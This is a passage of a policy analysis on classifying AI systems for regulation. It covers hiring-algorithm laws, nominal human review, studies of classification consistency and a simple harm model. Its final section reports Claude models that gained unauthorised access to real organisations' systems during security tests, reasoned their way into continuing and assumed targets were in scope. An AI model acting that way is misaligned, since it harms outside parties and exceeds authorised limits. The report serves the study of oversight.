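The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which sounds much broader than "solely". The department's rules narrow it considerably. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool qualifies only if the employer does one of the following:

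- relies on its output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors

An employer can influence the result through the weights. Suppose software scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the employer gives that score 40% of the weight, the interview 40% and a work sample 20%. The software does not outweigh the interview, so the second condition is not met. Two applicants then compete for a job:

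Applicant A: 0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 70 = 58

Applicant B: 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 72

B gets the job although A did better in everything people assessed. The city could argue that the software overruled the interviewers. The employer could reply that the interviewers never reached a conclusion of their own, since the company always adds up all three scores first.

### A missing audit proves nothing

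The main study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for published audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The employers were a random sample from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for low-wage work.

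| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but the data cannot show how many of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that their tool is outside the definition. Others may be waiting for an auditor, may be withholding an unfavourable audit, or may have put the audit somewhere the students did not look. Notices are even harder to count because employers may send them by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because they don't know which employers the law covers.

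The employers' replies suggest that the definition matters a great deal. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Several told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which would help under Article 22 but is not enough to exempt them from the New York law.

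The published results also look suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short of it. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could be useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The highest penalty for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, so an employer's lawyers may see not publishing as the less expensive risk.

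More audits have appeared since then. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 116 found up to November 2024. That is still few for a city of New York's size, though nobody knows how many there should be.

In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer in question.

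All 32 companies had published audits, so they had accepted that the law applied to them or at least acted as if it did. The 17 problems concern the quality of these audits and provide no information about employers that had quietly decided they were exempt. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because such evidence rarely surfaces under this law without an investigation. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

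That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. An investigator who can interview recruiters and watch the software in use is much more likely to find out how much weight its output carries than a student looking at a website.

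### California's definition of a human reviewer

The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates automated technology that businesses use to make significant decisions about consumers, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People will be able to find out how a business used the technology in a decision about them and, in some cases, opt out of its use. In its replies to public comments, the agency says it removed references to artificial intelligence from the rules, which apply regardless of the technology used.

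California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. The wording of "substantially" replaces resembles New York's, but California defines it as using the output to make a decision *without human involvement*. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology* quotes the definition. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

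The regulator's earlier draft, summarised in AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. Under that draft, a bank could not have avoided the rule by having a loan officer consider the score if the score was still a key factor. The final rule is easier to apply and leaves out many more tools.

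The same hiring software can fall under all three laws or none of them, depending on what the recruiter does. The table shows the most likely result if each law applied to the employer.

| How the employer uses the software | Article 22 | Local Law 144 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects applicants by itself | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter confirms its rejections without opening the files | Covered | Covered | Covered |
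| A trained recruiter reads each file and can change the result, but the score counts most | Not covered, unless the score settles almost every case | Covered | Not covered |
| The score counts no more than the interview | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered, if the reviewer meets the three requirements |

An applicant with a wrong score could lose the job in every row. The applicant usually cannot tell which row applies, either.

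California has gone further for people who already have a job. The bill SB 947 would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). If employers rely *primarily* on such a system, a human would have to review the case and the worker would have to get a notice. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a package of AI laws for workers by 1 October. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) reports that the package limits firing by AI, so it apparently includes SB 947.

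### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

All of these laws assume that a human reviewer makes a difference. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. Green also warned that oversight rules can make matters worse by making faulty systems appear safe and letting agencies blame the human reviewer.

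More recent experiments support the first claim. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not filling real vacancies. Recruiters who have to work with the new employee might take more care, though they may also have hundreds of files to review in a short time.

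Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. These were trained doctors with full authority to disagree, so they would seem to meet most of California's definition. Fatigue can make reviewers even worse, as it apparently did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

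Some evidence suggests, however, that people can catch a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screen calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the county's software display some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they could not see which scores were wrong. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, which is probably why they did better than people who mainly see the machine's answer.

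These results suggest that review can work when reviewers have their own evidence and some practice using it. They give little support to a rule that removes protections whenever a qualified person has looked at the output.

### The incentive to add a reviewer

A company can avoid the duties by changing the software, using it less, or adding a person. Adding a person is often the cheapest option. At ten seconds each, one clerk could confirm 10,000 loan refusals in about 28 hours, and every applicant would get the same answer as before. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise that businesses can avoid California's burdensome duties if humans are involved enough. They read the rules correctly, and a firm that responds by training good reviewers has done what the regulator wanted. A firm that hires the clerk has not, though it can also produce a record with a human name on it.

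A high rate of agreement does not prove that the clerk is failing to review decisions either. If the software is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with 98% of its decisions, but so would a careless one who changed 2% at random, correcting almost no mistakes and adding new ones. The SCHUFA test has the same weakness, since banks may almost always follow a score because it is good. This may not matter under Article 22, because the person affected still has an interest in an explanation. But if regulators treated frequent overrides as proof of real review, they would encourage banks to overrule good scores for show.

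### Reasons to keep the test

Someone who loses a job or is refused a loan may want another person to hear their reasons, even if a machine would be right more often. An applicant with a two-year gap on their CV can explain that they were caring for a parent, which the software may have no field for. Article 22 of the GDPR directly protects this claim to be heard by a person, and a low error rate does not fully satisfy it. A rule that looked only at harm could allow a very accurate system to dismiss people without anyone listening to them.

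The test also exempts tools that have little effect on decisions. Recruiters use software to schedule interviews, correct spelling and search their own notes, and a law that covered anything with some influence on hiring would require audits of all of it. Canada's directive is almost that broad, but it binds government departments, which are used to paperwork. The American "principal basis" test is another attempt to exclude minor tools. Any such threshold also exempts some influential tools, and New York's experience suggests that the damage is greatest when companies apply the threshold themselves and do not have to disclose the result.

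### Making the review real

California's three requirements are a sensible start, but they don't ensure that reviewers have enough time. Reviewers cannot use their training or authority if the employer allows ten seconds per file. A rule could set a maximum caseload, though the right number would differ between parking fines and asylum claims.

SB 947 addresses what information the reviewer uses. A California Legislature analysis, written before the bill's final passage, lists evidence a reviewer may use, such as personnel files, the worker's output and interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the system's output, it may not use that output to discipline or fire anyone. For example, if a warehouse system flagged a packer as too slow, the manager would have to find other evidence of this, and might discover that the packer had spent the week training a new colleague. The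 manager's position would be much closer to that of the Allegheny staff than to that of someone looking at a score and a confirm button.

Regulators could also test reviewers by mixing known errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch. This would distinguish the perfect reviewer from the random one, which the override rate cannot do. However, someone would have to make sure that no planted error reaches a real applicant, and reviewers may become more alert only while they expect a test.

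None of these measures would solve null compliance. Solving it would require employers to record why they consider their scoring software exempt and give that record to the regulator, much as providers must under the AI Act when they claim that a listed system is not high-risk. Green's proposal is more demanding. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review the case. A vendor that sells the same hiring tool to a thousand employers could produce this evidence, though a small employer could hardly do so for each tool it uses.

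## How consistently people apply the classifications

Under all of these schemes, someone has to decide which class a system belongs to. If two careful people choose different classes for the same system, the duties that apply to it depend on who assessed it. Canada's published assessments can't show how often this happens, because only one department scores each system. To find out, researchers have to ask several people to classify the same systems.

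### Impact and autonomy in the Georgetown test

Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, reports such a test by CSET. In two rounds in late 2020, 361 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read short descriptions of real systems and made 1,831 classifications. Each person used one of four frameworks:

| Framework | What people classified | Levels of autonomy |
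|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none |
| B | Autonomy and impact | Significant, some, minimal |
| C | Autonomy and impact | Action, decision, perception |
| D | Nine characteristics, including autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none |

In framework C, a system has "action" autonomy if it acts without a human, "decision" autonomy if it makes a recommendation that a human has to carry out, and "perception" autonomy if it only flags information for a human to evaluate.

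Aiken counted a classification as consistent if at least 65% of participants chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65% chose the experts' level. Framework C did best of the three short frameworks. Its users classified impact consistently for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two. On average, they matched the experts on 73% of their impact ratings and 48% of their autonomy ratings. Random guessing among three levels would match the experts about 33% of the time.

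The gap was even wider with framework D, whose users were consistent about impact for five of seven systems but about autonomy for only one, a tool that predicts drug interactions. 76% of participants rated that tool's autonomy as medium, while the experts rated it as low. Framework D's users also had trouble with technical questions, such as how a model had learned, partly because the public rarely has this information.

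An autonomy scale may be no easier to use than a risk-based or impact-based one, even though it requires no forecast of harm. In one of CSET's examples, a system finds icebergs in satellite images and automatically enters them in a database, which officials use to assess shipping routes. People could reasonably choose "action" if they focus on the database entry, or "perception" if they focus on the shipping routes. Even the raters for Cihon and colleagues, who could read the code, often disagreed about agents' actions.

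In half of the test of framework A, participants could consult a rubric, a one-page summary of the levels. Those without it matched the experts on an average of 43% of their ratings, and those who had it did significantly better. CSET gave everyone a rubric in the second round, so the test doesn't show how much a rubric helped with the other frameworks. Aiken also concludes that descriptive labels such as "action" make autonomy easier to classify. The evidence is weaker, because framework B's plain labels also did better than framework A's, and both B and C had shorter definitions.

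The participants were mostly unfamiliar with AI, but experts might also have classified impact more consistently than autonomy. Eleven US officials who took the test were consistent on 57% of impact classifications and 29% of autonomy classifications, though eleven people are too few to prove much. The results also depend on the 65% threshold. When CSET required only a simple majority, the share of systems with a consistent autonomy level more than doubled for frameworks B and C.

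### Company systems under the draft AI Act

The Georgetown frameworks had no legal force. In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, published a study of the draft law, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (Liebl and Klein, 2023). Liebl and Klein classified 106 company systems from their descriptions in a public library, asking whether each was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

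They judged 18% of the systems to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide how to classify another 40%. One system was possibly illegal.

| Company function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Research and development | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Production | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| IT and security (plus one possibly banned) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Logistics | 0 | 6 | 5 |
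| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Purchasing | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The European Commission had forecast that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. The share in appliedAI's sample was slightly higher, and it would rise to 58% if every unclear system turned out to be high-risk. But the sample can't refute the forecast, because it contained roughly equal numbers of systems from each function and left out AI for specific sectors, such as medicine and education. Human resources supplied about a tenth of the sample but nearly half of the high-risk systems. Liebl and Klein expected cautious companies to treat unclear systems as high-risk, but EU officials told them that most could end up in the lower class.

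The study doesn't report how often different assessors reached different answers, and an "unclear" result doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed. Some cases were unclear only because the description was too short. Some of the apparently clear cases were also debatable. For example, the study classified a bank's software for detecting money laundering as high-risk because it looked for crimes. That software would probably not be high-risk under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, which exclude an accounting firm's software for the same purpose.

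The draft guidelines therefore settle much of the doubt about when a company acts "on behalf of" law enforcement. They also help with several others:

- **Competing definitions of "safety component":** for regulated products, only the AI Act's own definition counts, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary.
- **Software that saves energy or improves traffic flow:** the draft separates safety functions from optimisation and quality control, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.
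- **The boundaries of a system:** the draft can treat linked AI systems as a single one, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

One of appliedAI's questions was about a phone app that predicts when a lift needs maintenance. The app is not part of the lift, but people could get hurt if it misses a fault. A rule about linked AI systems does not by itself determine whether the app counts as a component of the lift.

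appliedAI had asked whether, under the employment category, suggesting a route to a truck driver counts as allocating a "task". The final Act, rather than the guidelines, addressed this by listing task allocation only if it is based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, which excludes most route planners.

### Lawyers, engineers and ethicists

In later tests, people with relevant jobs applied the Act. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, gave eight cases to seven participants with legal backgrounds and nine without. Each person classified four cases using the text of the draft Act and four using a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a risk class. Four of the eight cases came from the Act, so their correct classes were known.

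On those four cases, participants were right 66% of the time without the tree and 72% with it. Each figure is based on 32 answers, so the difference is only two answers. Participants with legal backgrounds did somewhat better than the others, also by only a few answers.

Hanif and colleagues found poor agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

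| Cases | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| From the Act | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Known to be difficult | 0.23 | 0.09 |

One difficult case was a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep them driving longer. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and should be illegal, while others thought it helped drivers and employers and was only high-risk. The tree may have contributed to such disputes because its first question was whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values. Answering it requires the kind of judgement that the Act's list of uses is meant to make unnecessary. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

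In the same year, three compliance experts rated the riskiness of AI uses for *ExploreGen* (2024) and reached an agreement of 0.49 on a similar scale. Even that figure may be too high, because the experts saw suggested labels and may simply have accepted some of them.

People still have trouble classifying AI systems under the final text of the Act. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems with a web tool based on that text. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulties with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether EU product law requires an outside assessment; answering it can require detailed knowledge of about 20 other laws. In the observed sessions, several people misread the questions about banned practices because they imagined how someone might misuse the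 system instead of considering its intended purpose. The study didn't measure whether the employees reached the right class or agreed with each other, and its data were collected before the Commission published any guidelines on the definition of an AI system.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, a small one in which five AI ethics experts each classified two systems in the autumn of 2026. All five called a CV-ranking tool high-risk. The other system outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts body statistics. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one couldn't tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed. The researchers had chosen this system because its class was contestable. Most of the experts accepted every fact the researchers'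 software had extracted about it, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about how the law applies to those facts.

Together these results suggest that people agree when a system closely matches an item on the list and disagree when they have to interpret a broad term. The same seems true of the Act's duties. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the 87 requirements for high-risk systems into categories. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which risks were specific to AI.

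### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify thousands of systems cheaply, so a company could use one to check its whole inventory. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a model's classes for 138 uses of mobile and wearable devices matched those of two of the researchers in 85% of cases. A compliance expert then examined only the other 15%, so the check could not reveal mistakes that the model and the researchers had both made. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the figure is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

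*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) demonstrates risk classification by a model on scenarios created for the purpose. Of the scenarios the model labelled high-risk, 82% belonged in that class, and it found 88% of all the high-risk scenarios. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, where the choice of keywords could change the answer. Its detection rate for high-risk scenarios may be good enough for a first search through an inventory, but at that rate a company with 100 high-risk systems would miss about 12 if it checked only those the model flagged.

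A model can also match experts without having any useful judgement. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had their software write 37 legal requirements, then asked a model and the five ethicists to rate them. The model agreed with the majority on correctness every time, but a program that always gave a high rating would have done the same, because the experts found almost nothing wrong. The same could easily happen with risk classes. If 95% of a company's systems pose minimal risk, a program that labels everything "minimal" is right 95% of the time but misses every dangerous system.

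### Agreement is not validity

Perfect agreement among assessors would not show that a classification identifies harmful systems well. If a law put every system with a female voice in the top tier, assessors would almost always agree, but the tier would have little to do with harm. Here, a classification is *valid* if systems in higher classes cause more harm, or would without extra safeguards.

The accuracy figures above measure agreement with a reference answer, not whether that answer is right. In the Georgetown test, the reference was the judgment of a few experts, who sometimes disagreed among themselves. Hanif and colleagues used the draft Act, and the language models were scored against labels that researchers supplied. If the EU was wrong to put a use on its list, an assessor who repeats the mistake is still counted as accurate.

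Agreement still matters, because when two people put the same system in different classes, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is also much easier to measure than validity. Testing validity would require researchers to classify a large set of systems, follow them for several years and record the harm they cause. The people judging the harm should not know each system's class, since they may take an incident more seriously if they know the system is "high-risk".

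The researchers would also need to know how much people use each system. An example with invented numbers:

| | High-risk class | Low-risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a year | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Serious incidents | 50 | 500 |
| Incidents per million decisions | 5 | 0.5 |

The low-risk class has ten times as many incidents, but a decision in the high-risk class is ten times as likely to cause one. Comparing raw counts would make a sensible classification seem to rank the classes in the wrong order.

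Safeguards can also make a valid classification look useless. If testing and oversight prevent most of the harm in the high-risk class, both classes may end up with the same incident rate. Reporting rules could instead exaggerate the difference between the classes, because the AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems but not, in general, those involving other systems. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, researchers could avoid both problems by classifying systems now and measuring the harm before the duties take effect.

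According to Aiken, CSET staff used news reports from a public database of AI incidents to classify more than 100 systems with framework D. This showed that people can extract some of the necessary information from public sources, but it was not a test of validity. Every system in the sample had been involved in an incident, so there were no harmless systems for comparison, and the database over-represents incidents that journalists find interesting.

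A comparison group would make this method much more useful. For each system in the database, researchers could find a similar one from the same industry and year with no known incident, remove any mention of harm from both descriptions, and ask assessors to classify them. If assessors did not tend to put the systems with incidents in higher classes, that would count against the scheme. Such a study would still miss harms that nobody reports, such as wrongful rejections by software, which applicants usually never discover. It would also miss disasters that have not happened yet.

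The Commission has a practical reason to collect this kind of evidence. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, it will have to reassess risks whenever it updates the list of high-risk uses. Incident rates would let it check the legislators' original guesses about common harms, though not about rare catastrophes.

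## What each approach catches and misses

Until researchers follow classified systems for several years and measure the harm they cause, any comparison of the three approaches has to rely on examples, simple models and the few incidents whose details are public.

### Three systems, three rankings

A company might use three AI systems. The first ranks job applicants for a recruiter, who decides whom to interview. The second is a spam filter that moves messages to a junk folder without human approval. The third is a general-purpose agent that can use an employee's email, browser and payment card to do whatever the employee requests.

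The table classifies them by risk using the EU AI Act, by impact using Colorado's 2024 definition, and by autonomy using the five user roles that Feng and colleagues define.

| System | Risk | Impact | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranking | High | High | Low: the recruiter decides |
| Spam filter | Minimal | Low | High: nobody approves its decisions |
| General-purpose agent | Depends on which uses the provider's documents exclude | Depends on the task | Depends on the settings |

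The ranking tool has low autonomy, but a wrong ranking can keep someone from getting a job. The recruiter also has less control than it seems. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 files, the tool has in effect rejected the other 380 applicants without anyone considering them. A scale based on who takes the final step would miss those rejections.

The spam filter is the reverse case. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, companies can use most AI systems without additional legal obligations under the Act. The spam filter is one of these systems.

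Risk-based and impact-based approaches classify both of these systems the same way, but they could classify the same filter differently in another setting. At a benefits office, a lost message could make a claimant miss a deadline and go without money for a month. An assessment that started from the people affected might identify this harm. The EU's list of high-risk uses probably would not cover the filter, because it does not evaluate anyone's claim.

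None of the approaches gives the agent a fixed class. Suppose a shop owner asks it on Monday to book a dentist's appointment and on Tuesday to choose which of five job applicants to interview. Its impact rises sharply on Tuesday, while its autonomy stays the same. Its provider's documents don't change either, although the owner may take on a provider's duties by using it for hiring.

### A simple model of harm

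A formula can show why the rankings differ. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers below are invented.

expected harm = number of actions × error rate × chance that no person stops the error × harm per error

Risk is the product of all the terms, and impact is the fourth term. Autonomy mainly changes the first and third terms, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more, and people see fewer of its errors.

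Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 2% of its actions, and each mistake that nobody stops costs €5. If its owner approves every action, the expected harm in a month is:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 5 = €10

If the owner only observes, the agent gets through ten times as many actions, and the owner misses most of the errors:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 5 = €900

The harm is 90 times as large, although the agent is no less accurate and each mistake costs the same. The additional actions account for a factor of ten and the weaker checks for a factor of nine. The owner may accept the first factor, since the agent also does ten times as much work. Harm per action rises only by the second factor, from 1 cent to 9 cents.

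Now suppose the spam filter handles 10,000 messages in the same month, misplaces 0.5% of them, and nobody ever corrects it. A misplaced message costs 10 cents on average:

10,000 × 0.005 × 1 × 0.10 = €5

The filter is fully autonomous, but its expected harm is half that of the closely supervised agent. The filter would do as much harm as the unsupervised agent only if a misplaced message cost €18 on average.

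For the ranking tool, assume 500 applicants, an error rate of 4%, a recruiter who catches half the errors, and a loss of €2,000 for each applicant wrongly passed over:

500 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 2,000 = €20,000

Even if a recruiter caught nine errors in ten, the expected harm would be €4,000, more than four times that of the unsupervised agent. With these numbers, the ranking tool does the most harm of the three systems, although it is the least autonomous. The filter does the least harm and is among the most autonomous.

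Neither autonomy nor impact includes a system's error rate, and the EU, Canadian and Colorado rules also don't use it to classify systems.

The model is rough. It assumes that an owner who approves every action stops 90% of the errors. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands stopped only 13.6%, and at that rate the supervised agent's expected harm would be about €86 instead of €10. The terms also affect one another, because autonomy can increase the harm per error. If nobody is watching, a wrong payment at nine in the morning can lead to twenty more by noon.

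### Six ways to compare the approaches

A single label is unlikely to satisfy everyone who uses a classification, because they want to know different things. According to *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025), the main question for legal scholars is who is responsible when something goes wrong, for technologists how independently a system operates, and for ethicists when it should have the right to decide.

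| | Risk | Impact | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good for uses that the rule-makers foresaw | Good for serious effects on people, if the assessor looks for them | Good for unsupervised systems, including harmless ones |
| Ease of use | Hard, unless there is a list | Moderate | Moderate, and easier with access to settings and logs |
| Stability | Lists go out of date | Good | Definitions last, but products move between levels |
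| Main way to evade | Rewrite the intended purpose | Understate the effects | Add a nominal reviewer |
| Timing | Mostly before sale | Mostly before first use | Before and during use |
| Responsibility | Mostly assigns duties to the provider | Mostly assigns duties to the user of the system | Helps assign blame after harm |

Housing is one of Colorado's eight areas but not one of the EU's, so software that picks tenants for a private landlord is easier to catch with Colorado's test. Autonomy scales would miss much of this software if the landlord made the final choice, but they can cover an agent before anyone knows what people will use it for. Engin and Hand argue that when agents negotiate and share decisions, a fixed level of autonomy can hide failures of coordination. For example, two purchasing agents could each stay within their spending limits and still duplicate each other's order.

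Judging by the Georgetown test, untrained people find impact easier to classify than autonomy. The participants had only brief descriptions, though, and an engineer who can look up an agent's permission settings can classify autonomy more easily. Risk is the hardest to assess from scratch because it requires an estimate of every term in the formula, but it becomes the easiest when legislators replace the estimates with a list.

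**Stability.** Engin and Hand point out that some medical diagnostic tools have developed from narrow programs into systems that look up data and produce new analyses on their own, while their function in health care has stayed the same. A scheme based on purpose could therefore put the old and new tools in one class, while an autonomy scale would separate them. An autonomy scale would miss another of their examples, a recommendation algorithm that gradually becomes riskier as its training data change, because its level of supervision stays the same. Only repeated assessment of its effects would reveal the problem.

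Frequent reclassification also causes problems. Engin and Hand compare it to a statistical model that reacts to noise, and warn that categories which change too quickly leave companies unsure of their duties. Definitions of autonomy levels have lasted fairly well. Most of Sheridan and Verplank's levels from 1978 still make sense for software agents.

**Evasion.** Nominal review, in which a clerk confirms whatever the software suggests, is probably the hardest form of evasion to detect. Outsiders can read a provider's terms of service and, in Canada, a department's published ratings, but they can't watch the clerk work. Agents could make nominal review easier to detect if their software recorded how long each approval took, because a company would struggle to present 400 approvals at two seconds each as careful review.

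A regulator can check a product's purpose before it goes on sale, and the organisation that will use it can assess its impact before switching it on. Both checks depend on how people plan to use the system. Engin and Hand describe clinical software that starts as an adviser and becomes the effective decision-maker once doctors rarely override it. An assessment before launch would miss this change, but a record of overrides could reveal it. A hospital or company that sees a problem can also often reduce the system's autonomy the same day by restoring an approval step.

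Under the AI Act, regulators can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled after an incident, but this may not prevent the next one. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), points out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another.

**Responsibility.** Classification by autonomy helps most here because it shows who was in control when something went wrong. But lack of control is not always a good excuse. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that EU product liability law lets a manufacturer argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asks whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent the loss of control.

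### Where each approach works best

If a regulator has 20 inspectors and 5,000 systems to watch, risk is the best basis in principle, because it includes every term in the formula. A regulator using it would not inspect the spam filter first just because the filter runs on its own, or rank an extremely unlikely harm above a common one of similar severity. But ranking by risk requires reasonable estimates of those terms, and the EU's list does without most of them, so this argument only partly supports the list.

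Classifying by impact requires less guesswork than classifying by risk. Before a benefits office introduces new software, it doesn't know how often the software will make mistakes or how carefully staff will check it, but it can see what losing the benefit would do to a family. A class based on impact also stays the same if the office adds a reviewer or the vendor promises better accuracy. Impact-based classification therefore suits decisions where people should be able to get an explanation and appeal even if mistakes are rare.

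Classifying by autonomy makes the most sense for the agent, because its purpose and effects aren't settled in advance. Feng and colleagues cite scholars who argue that it is both more important and more difficult to anticipate harms from autonomous AI, especially as it becomes harder to trace who is accountable. A company that can't estimate the harm per error can still limit the number of actions the agent takes and require approval for payments. But autonomy would be a poor main basis for legal duties, because it would impose them on the filter and exempt the ranking tool.

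### Security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In these exercises, built by an outside partner, each model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human turns.

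The models would have had the same autonomy in a properly sealed test, because nobody would have approved their actions there either. But an error in a sealed test causes almost no harm, so the expected harm is close to zero however often the model does something it shouldn't. The same actions had real victims here because the connection was open.

An autonomy scale would have put these runs at or near the top whether the connection was open or closed. An impact assessment would probably have identified nobody at risk, since the designers thought the models could not reach anyone outside. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose apply only to a given environment, so the open connection would have invalidated one, but the people running the tests didn't know the connection was open.

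A risk assessment could have included the chance that the isolation would fail, but the estimate might still have looked reassuring. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, so an average over all those runs would have been small. Testing the connection directly before each run would have been more useful than any of the classes. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

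In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the configuration error was only part of the problem, because the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. To investigate the most serious incident, its researchers reran parts of the transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

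In another incident, a model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The instructions had not specified which systems it could attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The error rate in the formula therefore depends on the instructions and surroundings as well as the model.

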